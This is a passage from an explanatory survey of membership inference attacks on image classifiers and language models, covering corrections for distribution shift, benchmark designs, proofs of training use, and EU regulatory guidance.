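| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | Mostly clean against mostly noisy images | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
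| Pythia-70m, fine-tuned | Biden-era against Trump-era statement titles | Above 0.95 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

The linear regressions are the two models from the multi-run and one-run tests, now tested with 2,000 non-members from a shifted population. For the private model, ε was about 0.6, and the raw ROC curve rose above the limit that this guarantee sets for any attack. This did not violate the guarantee, which doesn't cover differences between populations. The corrected curve stayed under the limit. An evaluator who checked only the largest gap between TPR and FPR would have missed the problem, because that gap averaged 0.18, below the guarantee's limit of 0.30.

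With the true propensity scores, which are known because the data are simulated, the correction was almost exact. With learned scores, about a third of the excess AUC remained for the first model. That is a little worrying, because the classifier was the right type for this shift. It probably had too many features (2,500) for the data available. It did better on the private model, which has 400 features.

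The results at a fixed FPR are worse than the AUCs suggest. At an FPR of 20%, the true TPR against the private model was 20.7%, about the same as guessing. The corrected estimates were 16.5% with true propensity scores and 17.4% with learned ones, and they varied several times as much between samples. At the much lower FPRs that matter most for privacy, the estimate depends on the few highest-scoring non-members. With 1,000 members, a single non-member of weight 99 moves the corrected FPR by almost ten percentage points.

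For CIFAR-10, 90% of the members were clean images and 10% had added noise, and the proportions were reversed for the non-members. The classifier was a network pretrained on other photographs. The raw AUC was too high because the model has a high loss on noisy images whether or not it trained on them. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the same experiment (0.75 raw, 0.66 corrected, 0.65 reference), but in both versions the corrected AUC is within 0.02 of the reference. Overlap holds by design, with correct weights of 9 for clean non-members and 1/9 for noisy ones, but 1,000 weighted non-members have an effective sample size of only about 120.

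Even and colleagues tested the correction on models up to Pythia-12b, using six of the test sets that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. Removing non-members that overlapped with the training data had created a distribution shift in these sets. They estimated p from counts of common words, using a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees). The correction removed most of the attack's apparent success on arXiv papers, GitHub code and PubMed Central articles, where the shift was large. Both the shift and the correction were smaller on Hacker News, Wikipedia and general web pages.

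This experiment had no reference group, but other work supports the general result. *CheckMIABench* compares text that Pythia models had already trained on with text that came later in the same shuffled order, so the two have the same distribution. The loss attack had AUCs between 0.506 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with a standard error of 0.013.

The GitHub result is less secure. Duan and colleagues found that code was the only source on which attacks worked on a random split, so the correction may have removed some real memorisation there. The set also has only 268 non-members. If a fifth of the data is held out for testing, a balanced test set contains about 54 of them, and the standard error of the AUC is about 0.06 even before weighting.

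The last experiment fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a very small language model, on half of the titles of the Biden administration's press statements and used the other half as the reference. The non-members were titles from the second Trump administration. The two administrations' titles differ so much in language that the raw attack looked nearly perfect, but the corrected AUC closely matched the reference.

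This success is less reassuring because the classifier for the press statements counted only words that occur in at least 13% of titles, compared with at least 1% of documents for the Pile. Titles are short, so few words meet that threshold. A classifier that used every word could probably separate the two administrations almost perfectly, which would make most of the weights useless. The good result seems to depend on a classifier that detects enough of the shift to correct it but not enough to separate the groups. An evaluator of a closed model, unlike Even and colleagues, can't compare the outcome with a reference.

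### Overlap against hidden features

The same tension affects any use of the method on text. If the features include the whole document, they capture everything about it that could affect its score, so there are no hidden confounders. But the whole document often reveals its date, so p is close to 0 or 1 and overlap fails. With coarser features, such as counts of common words, the groups overlap, but the method doesn't correct for differences those features leave out.

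A trivial difference between documents can make overlap fail completely. In the Gutenberg set, a change in the preface's web links left many members with no counterpart among the non-members. In the invented example, suppose all 100 non-members are new-style. The raw advantage is then 0.29. A new-style document has a propensity score of 20 in 120 and a weight of 0.2, and the formula gives a "corrected" advantage of 0.53, which is further from the true 0.05 than the raw figure. An evaluator can detect this by adding up the weights, which should come to about the number of members, but here come to 20 instead of 100.

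Real classifiers rarely give a probability of exactly 1, so the failure can be harder to see. Even and colleagues clipped the propensity scores for the language models to between 0.01 and 0.99, which prevents numerical errors but also caps the weights at 99. A kind of record with a thousand members for every non-member then gets about a tenth of the weight it needs. Outcome regression avoids extreme weights, but it has to predict the scores of old-style documents from those of new-style ones, so it needs overlap too. The remedy is to drop the members that have no comparable non-members and say that the result covers only the rest.

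Sometimes no comparable non-members can be found. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues built their matched benchmark for OLMo 2, they left out arXiv and Wikipedia. No candidate non-members among the arXiv papers passed their filter for overlap with the training data, and there were no suitable non-members from Wikipedia.

Hidden features cause an error that is harder to notice, because the weights still add up correctly. Suppose that old-style documents in the first example are of two sorts, easy (0.7 if left out of training) and hard (0.5), and that the classifier can't tell them apart. Of the 80 old-style members, 60 are easy, but only 5 of the 20 old-style non-members are. Reweighting reduces the advantage from 0.28 to 0.13, but the true effect of inclusion is still 0.05. In a cutoff test, the most likely hidden feature is whether the text reports events from after the model's training, which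 a count of common words may barely reflect.

A partial check is to train a different blind classifier and test it on the weighted records. If it still beats chance, a shift remains.

In all four experiments, the shift raised the attack's score. Real shifts can also lower scores. Shi, Xiang and colleagues found that on academic papers, mismatched members raised one attack's AUC by 0.28 and lowered another's by 0.17. The formula makes no assumption about direction, so it should work either way, but that is untested. Their benchmark could be used to test this, since it has matched and mismatched members for the same non-members. Corrected scores on the mismatched set should be closer than the raw scores to those on the matched set, though they needn't be equal, because the members come from different populations. Attacks that differ mainly in their response to the mismatch should also get more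 similar scores after correction. Nobody outside the group that proposed the estimator seems to have published a test of it.

The theorem also assumes that records are independent, which is easy to violate. Many test sets contain dozens of snippets from each book, so a hundred books can look like thousands of independent records. If one snippet has a weight of 50, the other snippets from the same book are likely to have similar weights.

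### Making the non-members

*PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) generates synthetic non-members when matching real ones are unavailable. The auditor holds some known members, such as a hospital's own contribution to a jointly trained model. The auditor trains a generator on part of this data, pairs each remaining member with a synthetic record, and flips a coin to decide which of the two to use in the test. Two classifiers then predict which records are real. The baseline uses only the record, while the attack also uses the target model's loss on it. The attack's improvement over the baseline counts as leakage.

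The coin doesn't decide what the model trains on, so the synthetic records could still be recognisable as fakes. To allow for this, Kazmi and colleagues call a generator c-close if it produces every possible record with at least e^(−c) times its probability among the members. If the generator is c-close and the target satisfies differential privacy at ε (with δ = 0), then, apart from chance, at most e^c/(1 + e^c) of the baseline's positive guesses should be right, and at most e^(c+ε)/(1 + e^(c+ε)) of the attack's. The baseline's results therefore give a lower bound on c, and the attack's give a lower bound on c + ε. The reported leakage is the second bound minus the first.

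Like overlap, this condition is one-sided, and it caps a ratio of probabilities at e^c. The ratio was large in practice. For CIFAR-10, the baseline implied a c of at least 2.44, so at some threshold it could pick out real images with more than 90% precision. The reported leakage still came close to the results of audits with real non-members, which the table gives for the same kind of attack and for a black-box one-run audit without canaries.

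| Target model | *PANORAMIA* | Same attack, real non-members | One-run audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 20 passes over the data | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Same classifier, 100 passes | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| GPT-2 language model, 37 passes | 0.22 | 1.04 | 2.82 |
| Same language model, 150 passes | 2.40 | 3.60 | 5.73 |

The method works much less well on text, and its results on tabular data varied too much to be conclusive. Its advantage on images is an unlimited supply of non-members. With larger test sets, the measured leakage of the classifier trained for 100 passes rose to 2.62, compared with 2.23 for the one-run audit, which ran out of real non-members.

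Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not a lower bound on the privacy loss, since subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound. In the first row, the attack implied that c + ε was at least 2.76. If a stronger baseline had shown that c itself was 2.76, the measured leakage would have been zero. They therefore strengthened the baseline by adding the loss of a helper model trained only on synthetic data, which raised the bound on c by up to 1.19 on CIFAR-10.

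Even and colleagues object that *PANORAMIA*'s approach needs a lot of resources and data and gives no guarantee for estimates of an attack's performance. Those are fair points, but the guarantee for their own weighting method depends on a classifier whose error the evaluator can't measure directly. *PANORAMIA* also estimates a different quantity, a privacy loss in units of ε, while weighting estimates how well a given attack would do on matched data.

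### Selecting the records that look alike

An evaluator can also discard records until the two groups look the same. Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Nob-MIAs* on books from Project Gutenberg, with copyright disputes in mind. They took 7,300 books known to be in the training data of Pythia and OpenLLaMA and 2,400 that Project Gutenberg added later. They kept to the same publication dates as the earlier Gutenberg test and removed the library's prefaces. A classifier that counted words and short phrases still separated random samples of the two groups with an AUC of 0.84.

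Their No-Ngram procedure matches the groups on one difference known to the evaluator. It picks non-members one at a time so that their overlap with other training books, measured in sequences of seven characters, has the same distribution as the members' overlap. The matching worked as intended, but the classifier's AUC fell only to 0.82, so almost all of the shift remained.

In the No-Class procedure, Eichler and colleagues trained the classifier on one sample, then kept the remaining members and non-members for which its prediction was closest to 50%. A new classifier trained on the selected books had an AUC of 0.58, which is much better but still above chance. The selected books have propensity scores p near 0.5, so their weights would be about 1 and weighting is unnecessary.

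No-Class changes the target population. Weighting keeps all the members and estimates how much the model memorised books like those it trained on. No-Class keeps only books that could plausibly be either members or non-members, so a low score doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the typical old books it left out. The benchmark of Shi, Xiang and colleagues narrows the population in a similar way, since its members for some sources come from just above the developers' quality threshold.

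Eichler and colleagues tested several attacks on the selected books. The AUC of the best attack, which combines 52 measures, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 on OpenLLaMA but only from 0.69 to 0.67 on Pythia. The AUC of the Min-K% attack on Pythia rose from 0.54 to 0.67. The original shift may have been hiding a real signal, the selected books may be easier to detect, or the remaining shift may favour this attack. Without a random reference group, we cannot tell which of these explains the rise.

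They also doubt that the comparison around the cutoff date that Meeus and colleagues proposed is practical here, partly because developers often declare inaccurate cutoff dates. Weighting is less sensitive to this, since it can use old and new documents from any period. But a wrong cutoff can still put members among the supposed non-members, and the classifier would then give the most weight to the documents most likely to be mislabelled, because they look most like members.

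## Restoring random inclusion, and what an outsider can prove

Weighting is meant to correct a mismatch between members and non-members after training. A developer can avoid the mismatch by randomly choosing which records the model trains on, as the game does with a coin flip. An outsider who suspects that a finished model trained on a particular book or photograph can't do this and needs another way to prove it.

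### Letting chance decide

The simplest design is a random split, but as the Pile's filtered test sets showed, it works only if the developer removes duplicates before splitting. Some Pythia models were trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile's training part, but the held-out part still has its duplicates. Deleting held-out documents that also occur in the training part doesn't fix this, as an example in *CheckMIABench* shows. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in the whole collection. If both copies land in the training part, deduplication removes one, but if both land in the held-out part, both stay because neither has a match in the training part. Repeated rare documents therefore remain only among the non-members.

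Inserting canaries at random, as in a one-run audit, gives a cleaner comparison, but canaries are so easy to detect that the result is a poor guide to how well the model memorises ordinary text.

*CheckMIABench* relies on the order of training instead. Developers cut their text into blocks of fixed length, shuffle the blocks, and train on them in that order, saving copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way. At a checkpoint during the first pass, the model has trained on every earlier block and none of the later ones. The order is random, so earlier and later blocks have the same distribution. The evaluator draws members from before the checkpoint and non-members from after it, then attacks the checkpoint.

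| | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 million to 2.8 billion | 7 billion |
| Checkpoint attacked | Step 97,000 | Step 400,000 |
| Source of non-members | Steps 97,000 to 98,500 | Steps 401,000 to 452,000 |
| AUC of blind baselines | 0.490 to 0.505 | 0.491 to 0.496 |
| AUC of attacks | 0.487 to 0.513 | 0.490 to 0.521 |
| Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The blind baselines are at chance, as they should be, and no attack's AUC is significantly above 0.5. The 2.5% TPR came from MoPe, which adds noise to the model's parameters, on the smallest Pythia model. An attack that only guessed would do that well about once in 200 tries, and the Pythia tests alone produced 30 results, so it may be luck. On the largest Pythia model, MoPe's TPR was 0.6%.

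These results don't rule out a weak signal. With 1,000 records on each side and a standard error of about 0.013, the test would usually miss a true AUC of 0.52. The test also leaves out the strongest attacks, such as those of Hayes and colleagues, which need many reference models trained from scratch. An average over the whole Pile can also hide a source where attacks work, such as GitHub code.

### What these designs leave open

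Random splits, canaries and shuffled checkpoints all score many records on one model, so they leave interference in place.

The shuffle in *CheckMIABench* moves blocks rather than whole documents, and a long document can fill several blocks. About 98% of the blocks come before the Pythia checkpoint, so if one block of a book is a non-member, nearly all the rest of the book is probably in the training data. The model may then predict that block almost as well as if it had trained on it. The comparison is still fair, because chance decided which block came late. But it measures what the model learned from one block, while an author would want to know what the model learned from the whole book.

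How recently the model was trained on a record may also matter. The evaluator draws Pythia members evenly from 97,000 steps of training. Suppose membership were perfectly detectable for blocks from the last 1,000 steps and undetectable for all earlier blocks. Only about 1% of the members would be detectable, and the AUC would be about 0.505, which this test can't distinguish from chance. An evaluator who took members only from the last 1,000 steps would find an AUC of 1. Both figures would be correct, but for different target populations, so a benchmark should report both.

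After the first pass through the data, every block is a member, so the method can only test unfinished models. The final Pythia models went through the data about one and a half times and may have memorised more than the checkpoint did. The method also needs the training data, the checkpoints and the exact training order. The developers of Pythia and OLMo published all three, but the developers of Llama and Qwen did not.

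### Why an outsider can't measure the false positive rate

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a chatbot on her book has none of this. She needs evidence that would persuade a third party, such as a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership inference attack, existing or future, can provide it.

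Evidence against a developer is convincing only if it would rarely implicate an innocent one, so the novelist has to show that her attack has a low FPR. To define that rate, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer collected the book and then flipped a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. This is the membership game with the record and the other training data held fixed. The FPR is the probability that the attack flags the book when the model was trained without it. Estimating it requires training many such models, but the novelist doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and she would lack the computing power even if she did.

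She can run the attack on the finished model with other books that she knows were not in the training data. But this measures how often the attack is wrong across many books on one model, when she needs to know how often it's wrong about one book across many models. Zhang and colleagues show how much these two error rates can differ. Suppose models trained without her book have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, perhaps because its style suits some of them. On every other book outside the training data, the loss is always 1. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 makes no mistakes on the other books, so its measured FPR is 0%, but its true FPR for her book is 50%.

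Choosing comparison books is also difficult. Books published after the model's release differ from hers in the ways that blind baselines detect. Comparing documents from just before and just after the training cutoff helps only owners whose work appeared in that short window. The developer may also have collected a source long before the official cutoff, in which case both groups are non-members. OpenAI also acknowledges that some of its training data can postdate the cutoff. Recent documents are harder to detect because older ones have had more time to spread across the web.

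Maini and colleagues proposed a cleverer comparison, between the published text and unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues reply with an example in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia, and never on the novels, would still find the published version much more probable than the same pages about Leo Osborne, because publishing the books led people to write many Wikipedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair test would have to replace the name across the whole web and retrain the model.

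This argument shows that the error rate is unknown, not that it is high. On the school maths problems in the OLMo 2 benchmark, the best attacks were nearly perfect, so a positive result there is surely some evidence of membership. But the evaluators knew how accurate the attacks were only because they could check the labels. On a closed model, an outsider can't tell whether the attacks are as accurate on a given text as they were on the maths problems, or much less accurate, as they were on ordinary web pages. A judge who needs only a balance of probabilities might still give a positive result some weight, but nobody could tell the judge how much weight it deserves.

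### Proofs that need no retraining

The data owner can make the random choice instead of the developer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news site adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article before publishing it. The publisher then computes the model's loss on the real identifier and on 9,999 other random ones. If the model never trained on the identifier, the model doesn't depend on the publisher's random choice, so the real identifier is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it falls among the 100 lowest losses is then at most 1%. In general, if the publisher accuses the developer only when the real item's loss is among the k lowest of N, the FPR is at most k/N. The bound holds for any training data and training procedure, even if the model behaves oddly on some identifiers.

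The identifier must be something that nobody would quote or discuss, or the Harry Potter problem returns. A string hidden in a web page's code should meet that condition.

Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks as evidence of training. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model generates or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text will also use too many green tokens. In one example, a passage contains 28 green tokens when about 9 would be expected, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. Detection has worked when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked, but most publishers own far less than 5% of a large language model's training data. A novelist would also have to let a language model rewrite her prose.

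The third kind of proof that they accept works on text already published, and requires the owner to find a prompt that makes the model reproduce a long passage word for word. If the owner tries P prompts, and U continuations are plausible and about equally likely, a model that never saw the passage would reproduce it with probability of roughly P/U at most. With a thousand prompts and a billion plausible continuations, that is one in a million. This is why the usual advice is to use short prompts and long, unpredictable passages. The continuation of "1 2 3 4" proves nothing, because almost any model would produce "5 6 7 8". Nobody can count U exactly, but it is enormous for several sentences of original prose.

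A successful extraction shows that the passage was in the training data, though not that the developer took it from the owner's website, since another site may have copied it. A failed extraction shows very little, because a model trained on a book may be unable to reproduce it.

### One record or a whole population

Even and colleagues reply that tests on finished models are still worth improving. Canaries and watermarks require the owner to act before publication and to trust the model's provider, who can filter out hidden strings and controls the losses that a ranking depends on. Reconstructing a text is much harder than detecting membership.

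Even and colleagues' weighted estimate doesn't answer the objection of Zhang and colleagues, because it is an average over a population. Even and colleagues accept that nobody can identify the effect on a single record. An average effect of 0.05 is compatible with the developer having left any particular book out of the training data.

The estimate also starts from known members. An evaluator measuring how much of Wikipedia a model memorised can reasonably assume that Wikipedia was in the training data. A publisher can't assume this about its own archive when the legal dispute is over whether the model was trained on it.

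The publisher could instead treat the whole archive as suspected members and weight other texts to match it. If the developer never used the archive, and the weighted texts are as easy for the model to predict, the measured difference between the two should be close to zero. But other people may quote and discuss the archive more than the comparison texts. The model would then predict the archive better without having trained on it, and weights computed from the texts alone can't correct for that. Weighting is therefore weak evidence that a developer used a text, though it is a reasonable way to measure how much a model memorised.

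### Accusing many records at once

If an owner tests a thousand documents and few of them are members, most of the accusations can be false even at a low FPR. The expected share of accusations that are false is called the false discovery rate, and *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit it.

The attacker needs a calibration set of records known to be non-members. Each suspect's p-value is the share of records, counting the calibration set and the suspect itself, that look at least as much like members as the suspect does. If 3 of 999 calibration records do, the p-value is 4/1,000. The attacker then sorts the p-values and applies a stricter limit to the smaller ones. The attacker can accuse 20 of 1,000 suspects at a false discovery rate of 5% only if the twentieth-smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × 20/1,000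 = 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is then at most the chosen limit multiplied by the share of non-members among the suspects. In a test with LiRA on CIFAR-10, half the suspects were non-members and the limit was 15%. The measured rate was 14.5%, within the limit but almost twice the theorem's bound of 7.5%. One possible reason is that the main version of the method takes the calibration scores from surrogate models and the suspects' scores from the target, so the two sets may not be fully comparable.

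The theorem assumes that calibration records and suspects are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It therefore needs matched non-members, which an outsider testing a closed language model doesn't have. It is better suited to a developer checking whether a model has forgotten deleted records, one of the uses Zhao and colleagues tested.

### Look-alikes

Even with matched non-members, an attack can correctly detect that a model was trained on a certain kind of record but wrongly identify a particular record as a member. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which an auditor uses an attack with a very low FPR to accuse a company of training on certain private images. The company responds by collecting images that resemble the disputed ones but were certainly not in its training data. If the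 attack flags many of these too, the judge dismisses the case.

To test this defence, they trained image classifiers and picked the members with the highest scores. They then searched a separate public collection for the images with the same label that the classifier represented most similarly to those members. The table gives the results for one CIFAR-10 network, at the lowest FPR each attack could reach on ordinary non-members. The look-alike rates follow from the ratios that Rezaei and Liu report.

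| Attack | FPR on ordinary non-members | FPR on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.049% | About 18% |
| Average loss (Yeom and colleagues) | 17.5% | About 75% |
| Calibrated loss (Watson and colleagues) | 0.029% | About 3.4% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 0.011% | About 1.1% |
| An earlier attack by Rezaei and Liu | 0.009% | About 3.3% |

For another network, the calibrated loss attack was 1,842 times as likely to flag a look-alike as an ordinary non-member. That ratio is unreliable because the ordinary FPR was 0.003%, which is at most two false alarms among CIFAR-10's 60,000 images. The FPR on the look-alikes, about 5%, is more informative. Rezaei and Liu conclude that attacks detect memorised groups of similar records and can't reliably identify which member of the group was in the training data. That seems too strong for the searched images, since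 the better attacks flagged only a few per cent of them. But an auditor who promised one false alarm in ten thousand would still be badly wrong about the images that matter in the case.

False positives can be more common among closer look-alikes. The researchers also altered non-members slightly until the classifier represented each one almost like a member. On CIFAR-100, the calibrated loss attack flagged about 22% of these as members, at a threshold that gives a 0.01% false positive rate on ordinary non-members.

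Drawing non-members at random from D rarely exposes the problem. Suppose a model has memorised 100 unusual photographs, and the look-alikes of each make up one millionth of the population. Together the look-alikes make up 0.01% of the population, so a test with 10,000 random non-members will contain about one. Even if the attack flags every look-alike, the measured FPR rises by only 0.01 percentage points. That rate is correct as an average over D, but the accused company needs the rate for photographs like the one in dispute.

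Forensic scientists have faced both parts of this problem. They calculate the chance of a coincidental DNA match within the relevant ethnic group, because some genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. Tests of firearms examiners used to always include the right gun among the options. When a later study did not guarantee this, the rate of false matches rose from 0.02% to 1.5%.

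For some claims, the confusion between look-alikes doesn't matter. A woman who wants to know whether a face-recognition company used her photographs doesn't need to know which ones, so an attack that responds to any picture of her may serve her better than one that recognises exact files. Rezaei and Liu suggest that such attacks may work better for detecting people than records.

### Forging a training log

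A developer that trained on a record may be able to produce evidence that it didn't. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to build this evidence from the training log, which lists the batch of records used at each step and the model's parameters afterwards. Anyone with the data can check a log by repeating the steps. To remove a record, the developer finds each step whose batch contained it, tries 200 random batches without it, and logs the one that would have changed the parameters most similarly to the real batch. The forged log ends in almost the same model, and the record does not appear in it.

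Kong and colleagues tested the forgeries against several standard attacks, including LiRA. They count a forgery as valid if the forged model is very close to the original and the attack gives the same result for both. Forgeries were valid for at least 98.8% of the training records in MNIST and 87.8% in CIFAR-10. These percentages include records that the attack never flagged, whose use the developer has no need to deny, so the percentage among flagged records may be lower.

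The method fails for outliers, because no batch without such a record changes the model in the same way. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier trained on one record at a time. Membership is therefore hardest to deny for the people whom an attack can identify most confidently.

A forged log shows that the model could have arisen without the record, not that it did. A judge could reasonably distrust a log that appeared only after the accusation and give more weight to one that the developer had deposited with a third party during training. But the forgeries do show that, for a typical record, the finished model is compatible both with training sets that include the record and with others that don't, and better attacks can't remove that ambiguity.

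### Regulators and courts

Regulators mostly use these tests to check a developer's claim that a model doesn't reveal its training data. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. This matters because the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous models. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, even probabilistically, or obtain such data by querying the model. Regulators have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

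Developers can support their claim with evidence that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks. Slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025) list membership inference among the attacks to test, along with attribute inference, regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction.

The French regulator, the CNIL, applies a similar idea to systems built around a model. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* lets a provider argue that a system's safeguards take its use outside the GDPR, even if the model itself isn't anonymous. The provider's analysis must then include the results of re-identification attacks on the system. The CNIL and three partners, including the French cybersecurity agency, planned an 18-month project, *PANAME*, to build a shared software library, at least partly open source, that would make such tests easier to run.

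Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests by developers. Their objection doesn't apply there because developers can hold records out at random and, for smaller models, retrain without them. But developers benefit from a low score, so regulators should worry about whatever lowers it, such as weak attacks, too many canaries in one run, or test members that are harder than the non-members. Because an average can hide a few exposed people, an AUC near 0.5 is weak evidence of anonymity under a rule that concerns individuals.

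Plaintiffs in lawsuits over training data typically rely on extracted material instead of membership scores, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes image generators. In another case, authors suing OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. That is much weaker evidence than a reproduced passage, because a model could learn to summarise a book from its Wikipedia page.
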